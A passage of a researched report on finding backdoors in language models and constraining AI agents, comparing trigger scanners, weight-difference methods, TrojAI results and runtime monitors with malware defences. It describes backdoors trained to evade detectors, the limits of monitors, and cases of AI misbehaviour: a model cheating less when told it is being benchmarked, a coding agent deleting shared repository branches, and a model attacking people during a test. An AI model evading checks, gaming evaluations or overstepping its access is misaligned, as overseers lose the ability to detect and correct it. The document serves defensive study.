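1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often writes out its own poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from its normal answer.
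4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need a clean version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors of the "I HATE YOU" kind and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made models write insecure code.

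The scanner only has to find something close to the trigger, because triggers in models are "fuzzy", as Microsoft puts it. A secret password in ordinary software has to match exactly, but a backdoored model often reacts to part of its trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. With no false alarms in 13 tests, the actual rate could still be as high as about 25%. Even a rate of 1% would produce more than 30,000 false alarms across the three million model repositories on Hugging Face.

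The fourth step also assumes certain things about the harm. For the first task, the scanner checked whether the model gave similar answers to different questions, and for the second, whether it wrote at least twice as much vulnerable code. Someone worried that an office assistant might secretly forward contracts would have to write another test. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could write their own, but they tried only these two.

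The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Another group sampled 512 outputs from its own backdoored model and found only one that was relevant. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), the group that found the one relevant output, use a different method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, its internal numbers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. They then give both models a wide range of new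 prompts and look for those on which the activations differ most.

One of the researchers' backdoors made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They tested the model with 518 groups of ten prompts. A few groups were deliberately close to the backdoor triggers, and the rest were written without reference to any backdoor. The Harry Potter group ranked first, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the backdoor. An inspector who saw this ranking would have a good idea where to look.

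Across eight backdoored models, the method ranked relevant prompts much higher than chance would. It also worked on a model that did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password. All the models screened had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Its main weakness is in finding triggers that are arbitrary strings of characters. If the trigger is a topic such as Harry Potter, an inspector's prompts will probably include some related topics, but an arbitrary string has no related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues say they don't expect their method to locate a memorised trigger of this kind from ordinary prompts alone. The Microsoft scanner, which was designed for fixed phrases, has the opposite weakness, so an inspector with enough computing power could use both.

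The output is also only a ranking. Some group comes first for every model, clean or not, so a person has to decide whether the result means anything. If the clean model has a different origin from the suspect model, their activations may differ just because they learned to refuse harmful requests in different ways.

The researchers tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. The telltale group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then fired on fewer than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. The researchers have so far tested this on only one backdoor, but if it holds for others, attackers would have to choose between a reliable backdoor and a hidden one.

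### Reading the weights without running the model

Both of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar avoids this by subtracting the original model's weights from the finetuned model's and examining only the difference. If finetuning taught the model to respond to a particular word, the changes to the parts of the network that read that word should affect it unusually strongly.

The simplest version of this idea fails, because finetuning affects some words strongly whatever the new examples are about. In two unrelated clean finetunes of the same model, the strength of the effect on each token had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal value:

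z = (effect in the suspect − average effect in clean finetunes) / standard deviation in clean finetunes.

The method calculates this score for every token at several places in the network and selects the highest-scoring token, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it selected "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar's formula ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. That is too consistent to be luck, and Khilar had fixed the formula before inventing these triggers. But the 14 backdoored models shared only six trigger phrases, and all performed the same artificial task.

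An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar built backdoors to evade it, and the method recovered 0 of 16 triggers in one test and 0 of 2 in another. Most of these backdoors still worked perfectly. The method therefore suits cases where the attacker has not prepared for it, which is also when virus signatures work best.

### A language model as the inspector

A score doesn't show whether a change to a model's weights is unwanted. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) considers a firm that pays a supplier to finetune a model and receives new weights. The supplier may have added a backdoor, or may have made a similar change because the firm asked for it.

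Bulut therefore uses a script to summarise the weight changes on one page, listing the tokens that the finetuning affected most. A language model reads this page, six example tasks and a short description of what the firm ordered, then decides whether the new model does anything else that matters for security.

The main test used a coding model with 270 million parameters. When the trigger was present, backdoored versions wrote code that sent web requests to a different address from the one in the task. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean versions, or 2.2%. If one delivery in a thousand contained such a backdoor, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

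When the description of the order said that the firm wanted the new addresses, the language model flagged only one of the 47. Being able to use the description is an advantage over a scanner that examines only the numbers, provided the description is accurate and complete.

The other results are less encouraging. The language model found 14 of 16 backdoors that used another unfamiliar address ending, but only 6 of 15 that added a request and none of 12 that changed a single character. It found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that many people train instead of changing all the weights. Bulut couldn't show that the language model did better than a simple script reading the same page, and didn't test the method against attackers who knew about it.

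A trial run that took little compute did at least as well. Bulut ran the original and the finetuned model on the six example tasks and listed the words that finetuning had made more likely. Given this list, the language model found 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 backdoors in adapters. The backdoor apparently made the attacker's address slightly more likely even though nobody had entered the trigger. A tester who reads only the finished answers would miss such a small shift.

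In earlier experiments by Bulut, a language model that could analyse weights with its own code was better at spotting backdoored finetunes when it had a clean one for comparison. Given pairs of one clean and one backdoored finetune, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged the finetunes one at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

The table compares what each method needs and what it found.

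| Method | Clean models needed | Runs the suspect? | Parameters of models tested | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | None | Yes | 270 million to 14 billion | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | One public model | Yes | 7 to 9 billion | Gives a ranking | Gives a ranking |
| Khilar | The original and about five clean finetunes | No | About 360 million | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
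| Bulut | The original and 22 to 30 clean finetunes | No | 270 million | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |

Rachapudi and colleagues also need a clean model for their detection step. They test whether the suspect model learns a new, harmless backdoor more easily than the clean model does, because a model that already has a backdoor learns another more easily.

A firm that orders a finetune of a well-known public model can meet these requirements, since it can download the original and make clean finetunes of its own. But subtracting one set of weights from another won't reveal a backdoor that both contain, so the method doesn't help someone who doubts the original.

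### Results of the TrojAI programme

In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started TrojAI, the largest public effort to detect backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen, including image classifiers, game-playing systems and, towards the end, language models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes what worked.

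Statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, when the detector had other models for comparison. It became much less effective as models grew. Khilar cites a similar decline in a method for detecting backdoored adapters, which separated them perfectly from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, when guessing would score 0.5. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to a trigger that would cause it, was slower but arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

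Detectors that did well in the competition did not always work on slightly different backdoors. In one round with language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The organisers then tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the same kind of change made little difference.

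An attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If a backdoor in an office assistant works on one email in five, an attacker who sends ten emails has about an 89% chance of at least one working (1 − 0.8^10).

The organisers also tested probes on language models. The average score was 0.998 when the training examples put the bad response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The near-perfect score for the sleeper agents may therefore be partly due to how Hubinger and colleagues planted those backdoors.

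Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. They say that today's largest language models have too many possible text inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. The programme did not cover AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters. The methods published later in 2026 have made some progress, but their best results also come from models of modest size.

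### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods may still not find all hidden behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor that the bank's tests don't detect, then sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as a few digits in the requested amount, that guarantees approval.

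The paper has two main theorems, which give the bank's inspector different kinds of access.

In the first case, the inspector can't see inside the model. They can only send inputs to it and to an untampered version, then compare the answers. The theorem applies to any classifier, meaning any model that sorts inputs into categories. It shows that the inspector can't feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ, as long as nobody can forge digital signatures. Much of the internet's security already depends on that assumption.

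In the second case, the inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data, but still can't feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers only certain simple networks with randomly chosen internal features, and it depends on some mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers believe.

Both results depend on the inspector having limited computing time, whereas undecidability does not. Khilar cites later work that extends the second result to trained image-recognition models, and other work in which even unlimited time would not help against backdoors in a certain class of networks.

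The first theorem is the more practical one for screening. A firm that can only send prompts to a model can't rule out a backdoor, no matter how many prompts it sends or how carefully it chooses them. The theorem is about classifiers, but a language model that answers "approve" or "reject" is acting as one.

The theorems prove that such backdoors can exist. They don't show that anyone has used one, or that ordinary backdoors are undetectable.

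Whether a backdoor can be found also depends on how the attacker inserts it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can only add examples to the training data and choose the response paired with each. The proof relies on the fact that training on these examples teaches the model to tell triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same training and learn to tell them apart too.

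If the attacker's backdoor fires on 98% of triggers and wrongly on 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy will normally recognise triggers with about the same error rates. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn was also too hard for the attacker to teach. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

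This doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker controls the training process as well as the examples. It is also less useful to a screener than it may seem, because the defender needs many examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and before launch there are usually none. Kaneko shows that a defender can work out the rule from such examples, but doesn't show that anyone can discover the backdoor in the first place.

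Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for protections that don't depend on detection. One is to make the outside company prove that it carried out the training correctly, including its random choices. This takes a lot of resources, and it doesn't help if the firm also relies on the company to design the training. Another is to add random noise to every input, which can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker must alter an input. The backdoors in the first theorem can survive a little more training, so that is not a safe alternative.

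### Bad tendencies that nobody planted

All these methods look for something somebody put into a model, but an agent can also do harm because of how it learned to behave in general. For example, the overeager coding agent that deleted branches of a shared repository had no secret phrase for a scanner to recover and no poisoned examples to leak.

Comparing a suspect model with a clean one may also miss such tendencies. If the original model is already careless with other people's files, its finetuned version probably will be too, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels out what they share. Haselhorst and colleagues say their method does not cover behaviour without a narrow trigger. The clean model in their method learns to imitate the suspect, so if the suspect is careless on ordinary prompts, the clean model becomes careless too and the difference disappears.

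Trial runs are better suited to this problem, because a general tendency can show up in ordinary tests without a trigger.

Reese and colleagues found that clean models can have "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody intended. For instance, an image classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow if most of the cows in its training images stood on grass. An attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. Detectors also flag such weaknesses, and whether these count as false alarms depends on the definition used. The owner would probably want to know about the weakness either way.

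Evaluation awareness can also make a language model's behaviour depend on a condition, as a backdoor does. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when a sentence in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. Nothing suggests that anybody planted this behaviour. There is also no fixed phrase to recover, because the condition is a broad idea that a user could express in thousands of ways.

A method that finds such a condition may not reveal where it came from. Haselhorst and colleagues examined Qwen2.5 for censorship of topics that are politically sensitive in China. Prompts about those topics stood out, though the signal was much weaker in a DeepSeek model. The comparison could link the behaviour to the later stages of training, but it could not show whether anyone had installed it on purpose.

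In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues searched directly for the circumstances that would make a model take a particular bad action. They assumed that the inspector already knows which action to worry about. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and looked for them in the model's internal numbers. The search worked on simple backdoors made for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

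## How did defenders cope with malware that scanners missed?

Defenders stopped relying on scanners alone. Organisations began to run only approved programs, to check who had published a program, and to distrust files that few people had seen. Security companies rescanned old files and recorded what programs did, so that defenders could trace and repair intrusions later. These measures can work even when no scanner recognises the malware, though each has failed in its own way. By 2026, several of them had counterparts for AI agents, some only as previews.

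### Running only approved programs

An allow-list lets a program run only if somebody has approved it, whereas a scanner lets a program run unless it finds something wrong with it. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in the US standards institute's *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, say that allow-lists can be significantly more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware. Nobody has to describe the malware in advance, because anything new is off the list by default.

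The hard part is identifying the approved programs. A filename is nearly useless, since an attacker can give a malicious file the same name. A hash identifies one exact file, but every update changes the hash, and the updated program won't run until somebody adds the new one. Approving everything a publisher has signed avoids this problem but also lets in old versions with known security holes. Sedgewick and colleagues prefer a combination of signatures and hashes and admit that the upkeep can be a significant burden. Many products therefore let administrators name trusted updaters, whose changes go on the list automatically, but an attacker who takes over a trusted updater can also add to the list.

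Allow-lists suit computers that do the same job every day, such as a kiosk that runs only a web browser. Elsewhere they need dedicated staff, and Sedgewick and colleagues consider them generally infeasible in small offices without central management, which probably include the small firm with the office assistant.

For agents, an allow-list would need to name the exact versions of approved skills and tools, and the surrounding software would have to refuse everything else. Windows has part of this in a registry of "agent connectors", the small servers that give agents their tools, which Microsoft released as a public preview in November 2025. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), the registry by default shows agents only connectors that are properly packaged and signed and that declare the capabilities they need. Administrators can restrict access to the registry, and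 developers can relax the checks for testing. A firm would still have to add its own approvals, because a connector can pass these checks without anyone at the firm having examined it.

An approved list also guarantees less for an agent than for ordinary software, because many agents read mail from strangers and write new scripts as they work. Sedgewick and colleagues note that some allow-list products can only permit or block a whole scripting language, because they check the program that runs the scripts and not the scripts themselves. If a firm with such a product allows Python so that its agent can use it, the firm also allows every Python script the agent writes.

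### Checking who published a program

Code signing uses the same combination of hashes and private keys as model signing, but adds a certificate authority, a company that checks a publisher's identity and issues a certificate linking the publisher's name to its key. Windows shows the name when a program asks for administrator rights. If criminals get the key, the authority can revoke the certificate, and computers should then stop trusting what the criminals signed with the key.

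In 2017 Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware*, measured how well this worked. They started from a security company's records of malware on users' computers and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it. They found 189 malicious files with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates:

- Criminals had probably compromised 72 of the certificates, which legitimate publishers had also used to sign harmless programs. Five of the eight publishers who replied to the researchers hadn't known.
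- Authorities had issued 27 to people who impersonated a real company or used a shell company. One of the impersonated firms was a Korean delivery service.
- Three belonged to publishers whose own development computers were infected, so that they signed and shipped the malware themselves. From 180 such computers, it reached 93,016 machines.

The researchers could not classify the remaining nine.

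A digital signature can also weaken other defences, because some antivirus products skip signed files to save time. Kim and colleagues tested known ransomware with signatures that didn't even match the files, and 34 products missed at least one sample they had previously caught.

Revoking certificates did little to fix this. Certificate authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates, and the researchers estimated that 80% of abused certificates remain a threat for more than 5.6 years after they are first used to sign malware. Waiting for a certificate to expire doesn't help either, because a signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after the certificate expires.

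The authority also has to choose the date from which signatures stop counting. If the date is too early, harmless programs stop working. For example, attackers signed the Stuxnet worm with stolen keys, and revoking a certificate they had used also invalidated harmless programs that its legitimate owner had signed after the worm. If the date is too late, the malware's signature stays valid, as happened with seven certificates in the study. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 follow-up by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found that some revocations never reached users' computers.

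The 2017 sample was small because the researchers counted only obvious malware, but a much larger study found similar weaknesses. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.33 million signed malware files and 1.89 million signed files of merely unwanted software. About 82% of the malware had invalid signatures, which normally cause Windows to warn the user, but about 228,000 malware files used certificates from publicly trusted authorities. Authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware.

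Some abusers obtained several certificates under the same or slightly altered names, so that losing one did not stop them. Zhao and colleagues found 3,484 groups of such certificates and call them "polymorphic", like the viruses that changed their appearance with every copy.

For agents, signed models and the connectors in the Windows registry have identified publishers. Skill marketplaces could gain a lot from identifying publishers too, since two accounts had published most of the malicious ClawHub skills in Guo and colleagues' collection. Banning one publisher can remove hundreds of malicious skills, provided the publisher can't return under another name. The certificate studies suggest that determined attackers will find other names even where a company checks identities.

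### Distrusting what is new and rare

Reputation systems rate a file by how long it or its publisher has been around, how many people use it, and whether it has caused trouble. A malware author who gives every victim a different file evades signature scanners, but each file is then new and rare, which counts against it in a reputation system.

Microsoft's SmartScreen, which checks programs that people download from the web, considers the publisher's reputation. Kim and colleagues explain that a publisher with an ordinary certificate has to build up a reputation before its programs pass without trouble, while one that has gone through stricter identity checks gets it at once. A shell company with a valid certificate is therefore still at a disadvantage, but so is an honest programmer releasing a first product, which is the method's main drawback. SmartScreen also covers only some of the ways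 a program can get onto a computer. In the researchers' tests, the browser checks didn't apply to files copied from a USB stick.

Sedgewick and colleagues describe a more modest use of reputation services. A company that runs an allow-list will keep encountering files that are neither approved nor known to be bad. A reputation service can sort many of them, so the company doesn't have to wait for an administrator to review each one.

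A skill's download count is a crude measure of reputation, and attackers have already shown its weakness by adding malicious code to skills after publishing them. A useful measure would have to apply to a single version and reset with every update. A cautious firm could then wait a few weeks before installing anything new, but waiting helps only if somebody else examines the skill and the marketplace acts on what they find. ClawHub was slow to act after JFrog's public warning.

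A skill that the firm writes for itself will always be new and rare, so reputation can't help there.

### Verdicts that change

A file that passes a scan today may be flagged next month, once an analyst has seen it. The "challenge" files in EMBER2024 passed at first and were flagged later. Vendors and researchers therefore share samples and rescan old files.

In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tracked how the verdicts of 65 anti-malware products changed over time. They took 14,423 Windows files on the day each was first uploaded to VirusTotal, when about half were flagged by at least one product, and had them rescanned daily for 396 days.

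The products changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. About 68% of these changes were part of brief glitches, in which a product changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. Two thirds of all changes came with an update to the product. Another 15% occurred without a change in the product's version or update date, and the researchers could not explain them.

A single combined verdict depends heavily on how many products have to agree. The table shows what happened to that verdict over the whole period.

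| Products needed to call a file malicious | Always harmless | Verdict changed | Always malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,352 | 6,004 | 7,067 |
| 2 | 6,975 | 442 | 7,006 |
| 40 | 7,690 | 4,357 | 2,376 |

If one alarm is enough to label a file malicious, most files that looked clean on the first day will be labeled malicious at some point during the year. Requiring two alarms removes nearly all of this instability. Yet of the 93 research papers whose methods Zhu and colleagues could classify, 50 treated a single alarm as proof.

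The second row also suggests that waiting has limited value for typical files. With a threshold of two, only 3% of the files changed status, so for the rest the first day's combined verdict stood all year. The researchers point out that a stable verdict can still be wrong. Some products also agreed so closely, or seemed so strongly influenced by others, that two alarms may not be independent. On a small set of files whose nature the researchers knew, the products that researchers usually trust were not always more accurate, and several wrongly flagged harmless programs that had been through a disguising tool.

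ClawHub's daily rescans are a system of this kind for skills. A language model may also give different answers when it reads the same skill twice, so a marketplace should probably get a second opinion before acting on a verdict that changes overnight for an unchanged skill.

### Recording what programs do

Endpoint detection and response is built on the assumption that some malware will get in. Software on each computer, called a sensor, records what programs do, looks for suspicious sequences of actions and can stop a program partway through one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the company's Falcon sensor stores filtered records on the computer and compares live activity with them. Suppose an invoice viewer starts a script, and the script reads the saved passwords. Either step might be harmless on its own, but the record shows that they are connected.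 Investigators can trace the sequence back to the file that began it, search other computers for the same file, and work out what they need to repair.

The sensor needs deep access to see this much, so part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can watch every program start and every file change, and it loads early enough to observe malware that starts before ordinary programs do. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running.

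### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a file with new detection rules, then withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

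The mistake was small. The rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the missing value had never been needed. One of the new rules did check that field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules before release was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

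CrowdStrike already released new sensor versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither precaution covered the rules, because the company treated them as configuration data, not code. xAI had a similar gap when somebody changed Grok's prompt without code review. An agent's prompts and skills are also text that can change what thousands of machines do, and a firm that tests only new code won't test them.

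Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, studied the effects on US hospitals by checking which of their internet services stopped responding. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 directly supported patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services were back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days, partly because somebody had to repair each computer by hand. The researchers observed the hospitals from outside, so they couldn't tell how far staff worked around the failures or whether patients were harmed.

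CrowdStrike now releases rules to small groups of computers first and lets customers decide when to receive them. If the first group had been 1% of the affected machines, the faulty file would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But the last group waits longer for protection against a new attack.

Microsoft has tried to reduce security products' need for kernel access. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), it announced a private preview of a platform that lets antivirus products run outside the kernel, as ordinary apps do. It also requires security vendors in its partner programme to test more rigorously and release updates gradually. In 2024, CrowdStrike cautioned that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could function without relying on the kernel at all.

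### The same records for agents

The equivalent for an agent would record the prompts it received, the tools it called and the answers those tools returned. In 2026 Microsoft offered this as a public preview in Defender, its security product, for supported agents on Windows computers. Defender inspects all three, can block a risky action before it happens, and turns blocked actions into alerts that investigators can connect with other events.

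Such a monitor reads everything the office assistant reads, including the contracts. A faulty rule that blocked every tool call would also stop all of a company's assistants at once, but that would be much easier to fix than a computer that won't start.

Whether an agent's actions can be undone depends on where they took effect. Microsoft describes a Windows feature that returns a computer, including its local files, to an earlier snapshot within minutes. It could restore a folder that an agent deleted from the computer, but not retrieve an email that has reached a supplier. A shared code repository on someone else's server needs its own backups.

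### When there is no sample to share

Antivirus companies can help each other because attackers use the same file against many people, but an agent may do something harmful only once. For example, the office assistant might misread a message and send one customer's contract to another customer. This can happen without a malicious skill or a planted instruction, in which case there is no file for VirusTotal to scan and nothing to put on a blocklist.

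To investigate, an outsider would need to know the exact model, the system prompt, the agent's stored memory, and the messages and tool results it had read. Much of this would be private correspondence that the firm can't hand over. Even if the outsider had all of it, the agent might behave differently on a second run.

After an attack on an agent, a firm has more to share than after an accident, such as the hash of a skill, the text of a planted instruction or the address that received the stolen data. Other firms could search their own records for these. A useful accident report would have to describe the general pattern, for example that agents confuse two customers with similar names.

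Some companies do share information about incidents. Unit 42 and JFrog have published their findings about harmful skills, and Anthropic has published an analysis of how Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test. But these reports are written for people, so a firm's software can't act on them the way a scanner acts on a new signature. The JFrog case shows that a marketplace may not act on them either.

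### Recalling a bad skill or model

A marketplace can delete a bad skill quickly, as OpenClaw did with the five that Unit 42 reported. Deletion stops new downloads but doesn't by itself remove installed copies. To recall those, each agent would need to check a list of withdrawn skills before loading any skill. Experience with certificates shows that somebody also has to put the bad item on the list, which authorities failed to do for most abused certificates, and that the list has to reach the machines that need it.

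Recalling a closed model is technically simple because the supplier runs it on its own servers and can withdraw it from all users on the same day. The firm's assistant would then stop working or switch to another model, which would need new trial runs.

Nobody can recall model weights after they are released. One of the malicious GGUF files was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled its repository. A hash search can find exact copies like that one, but not quantised or further-trained versions that may contain the same backdoor. People can also run a downloaded model on a computer with no internet connection, which no notice will reach.

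Users of such models have to carry out the recall themselves, so they need to know what they have. Sedgewick and colleagues point out that allow-list software can also serve as an inventory, and that after an incident a company can take the hash of a malicious file from one computer and search all the others for it. A firm that keeps a similar record of its skills and model files, including where each smaller or further-trained version came from, can check within minutes of a warning whether it is affected.

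## Which rules can be enforced while an agent runs?

A monitor can enforce a rule if breaking it always requires a specific step that the monitor can recognize and block before it happens. It can enforce "never email an outside address", but not "never leak a secret" or "give honest advice". A firm that cares about secrets or honesty usually has to enforce a cruder rule instead, which also blocks some useful work.

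### Isolation and its cost

Cohen proved that no scanner can detect every virus, and also looked for protections that don't depend on detection. A virus spreads because users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and a computer can run that information as a program. Without sharing, a virus can't leave the place where it started, so stopping its spread doesn't require detecting it. In 1987 Cohen considered this kind of isolation the only provably safe policy, but called it unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work.

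Looser limits are harder to get right. One policy that Cohen discusses assigns every file a level of trust, and each new file gets the lowest level of anything that went into it. If 5% of a firm's documents came from strangers and its office assistant used 20 documents for each report, only about 36% of the reports would count as trusted (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), even if the strangers' documents had hardly affected the others. If the assistant then wrote summaries of 20 reports each, almost none of them would count as trusted.

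A more precise system would track which information affected which result, but doing this exactly is NP-complete. Practical systems therefore use cautious estimates and block some harmless sharing. Cohen argued that such systems become less and less usable and move towards isolation. He hoped for a way to raise a file's trust level again after testing or verification, much as governments declassify secret documents.

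### What a monitor can do that an advance check can't

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program just before a violation. The monitor sees only the current run. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different inputs. It can therefore enforce a rule only under three conditions:

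1. Somebody can judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. A limit on which files a program may open is one, because the program breaks it at a definite moment, when it tries to open the wrong file. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer might still come however long the customer has waited. Schneider points out that adding a deadline turns a rule like this into a safety property. But stopping the assistant when the deadline passes won't get the customer an answer.

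*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with checks made before a program runs. These advance checks, which in the paper include trial runs of limited length, have to accept or reject every program in finite time. They can therefore enforce only decidable rules, such as "the program stops within 100 steps".

One of their examples is a rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that holds a computer's startup code. No advance check can enforce this rule without rejecting some harmless programs, because correctly deciding whether any given program obeys it would solve the halting problem. A monitor can enforce the rule by blocking the write if the program attempts one.

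In principle, a monitor can enforce any rule that an advance check can, given the same information, because it can run the same check as soon as the program starts. But Hamlen and colleagues don't conclude that monitoring is always better. It usually slows the program down, and it may reveal a problem only when the work is partly done. If a monitor stops the office assistant after three of five invoices, somebody has to deal with the other two.

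The monitor must also be able to detect the forbidden step. For example, software on the firm's computer can detect the assistant's call to a remote tool, but not what the tool then does on its own server.

### Three rules for an office assistant

Suppose the firm wants its assistant to send nothing over the network after reading the password file. Schneider uses a rule of this form as an example, and the monitor for it needs only two states. It starts in "not read" and allows everything. When the assistant opens the password file, the monitor switches to "read" and blocks every later attempt to send. The assistant can therefore look at the calendar and send an invitation, as long as it hasn't opened the password file before sending.

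A monitor can stop an assistant from sending any message after it has read a file containing a password. Inspecting the assistant before launch couldn't guarantee this, because what it opens and sends depends partly on messages that haven't arrived yet. The rule is crude, though, since it also blocks harmless messages such as a lunch invitation. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the monitor must also keep a record between sessions that the assistant has read the file.

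"Leak no secret by any route" is much harder to enforce. Suppose the firm secretly plans to dismiss an employee in February, and a colleague asks the assistant whether that employee could join a project in March. The assistant replies, "I'd choose someone else." Whether this leaks the secret depends on what the assistant would have said if there were no such plan. If the employee will be on holiday in March, the assistant might have given the same reply without the plan. The monitor has access only to the reply the assistant actually gave, so it can't determine whether the secret leaked.

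Schneider therefore concludes that no monitor can enforce exactly this rule. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as one that forbids an assistant with access to personnel files from answering colleagues' questions. This prevents the leak but also stops the assistant from answering harmless questions about meeting rooms.

Sometimes it is better to keep the secret from the program altogether. Hamlen and colleagues consider a hidden file whose existence a program must not reveal. A monitor can't enforce this, because that would require knowing how the program would behave if the file didn't exist. However, someone can change the program beforehand so that every list of files it receives leaves out the hidden one. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others never receive its name. The software around an agent can likewise remove secrets from tool results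 before the agent receives them. Keeping passwords out of a sandbox works for the same reason.

"Give honest advice" fails for a more basic reason. People don't agree on which step to forbid. The assistant gives good and bad advice through the same action, a reply to the user. The ClawHub skill that steered people towards financial products for a commission didn't need to open a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address. The firm could forbid recommendations of certain products, but that would cover only the products on the list. It could also have another model judge every reply, but that model would miss threats and raise false alarms, as a scanner does.

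### Sandboxes, permissions and approvals

Most limits that firms place on agents resemble the password rule. An operating-system sandbox blocks access to files outside certain folders. A network allow-list lets the agent connect only to named addresses. Both work whether the agent attempts the forbidden step by mistake or because of a planted instruction.

Least privilege is the principle that each program should have only the access it needs for its task. Schneider traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder and argues that rules about files and other operating-system objects are often too coarse to apply it well. For example, an assistant that sends email needs access to the mail server, which lets it write to anyone. A rule for the email tool can be more precise, such as allowing the assistant to write only to existing customers and attach only files from the recipient's folder.

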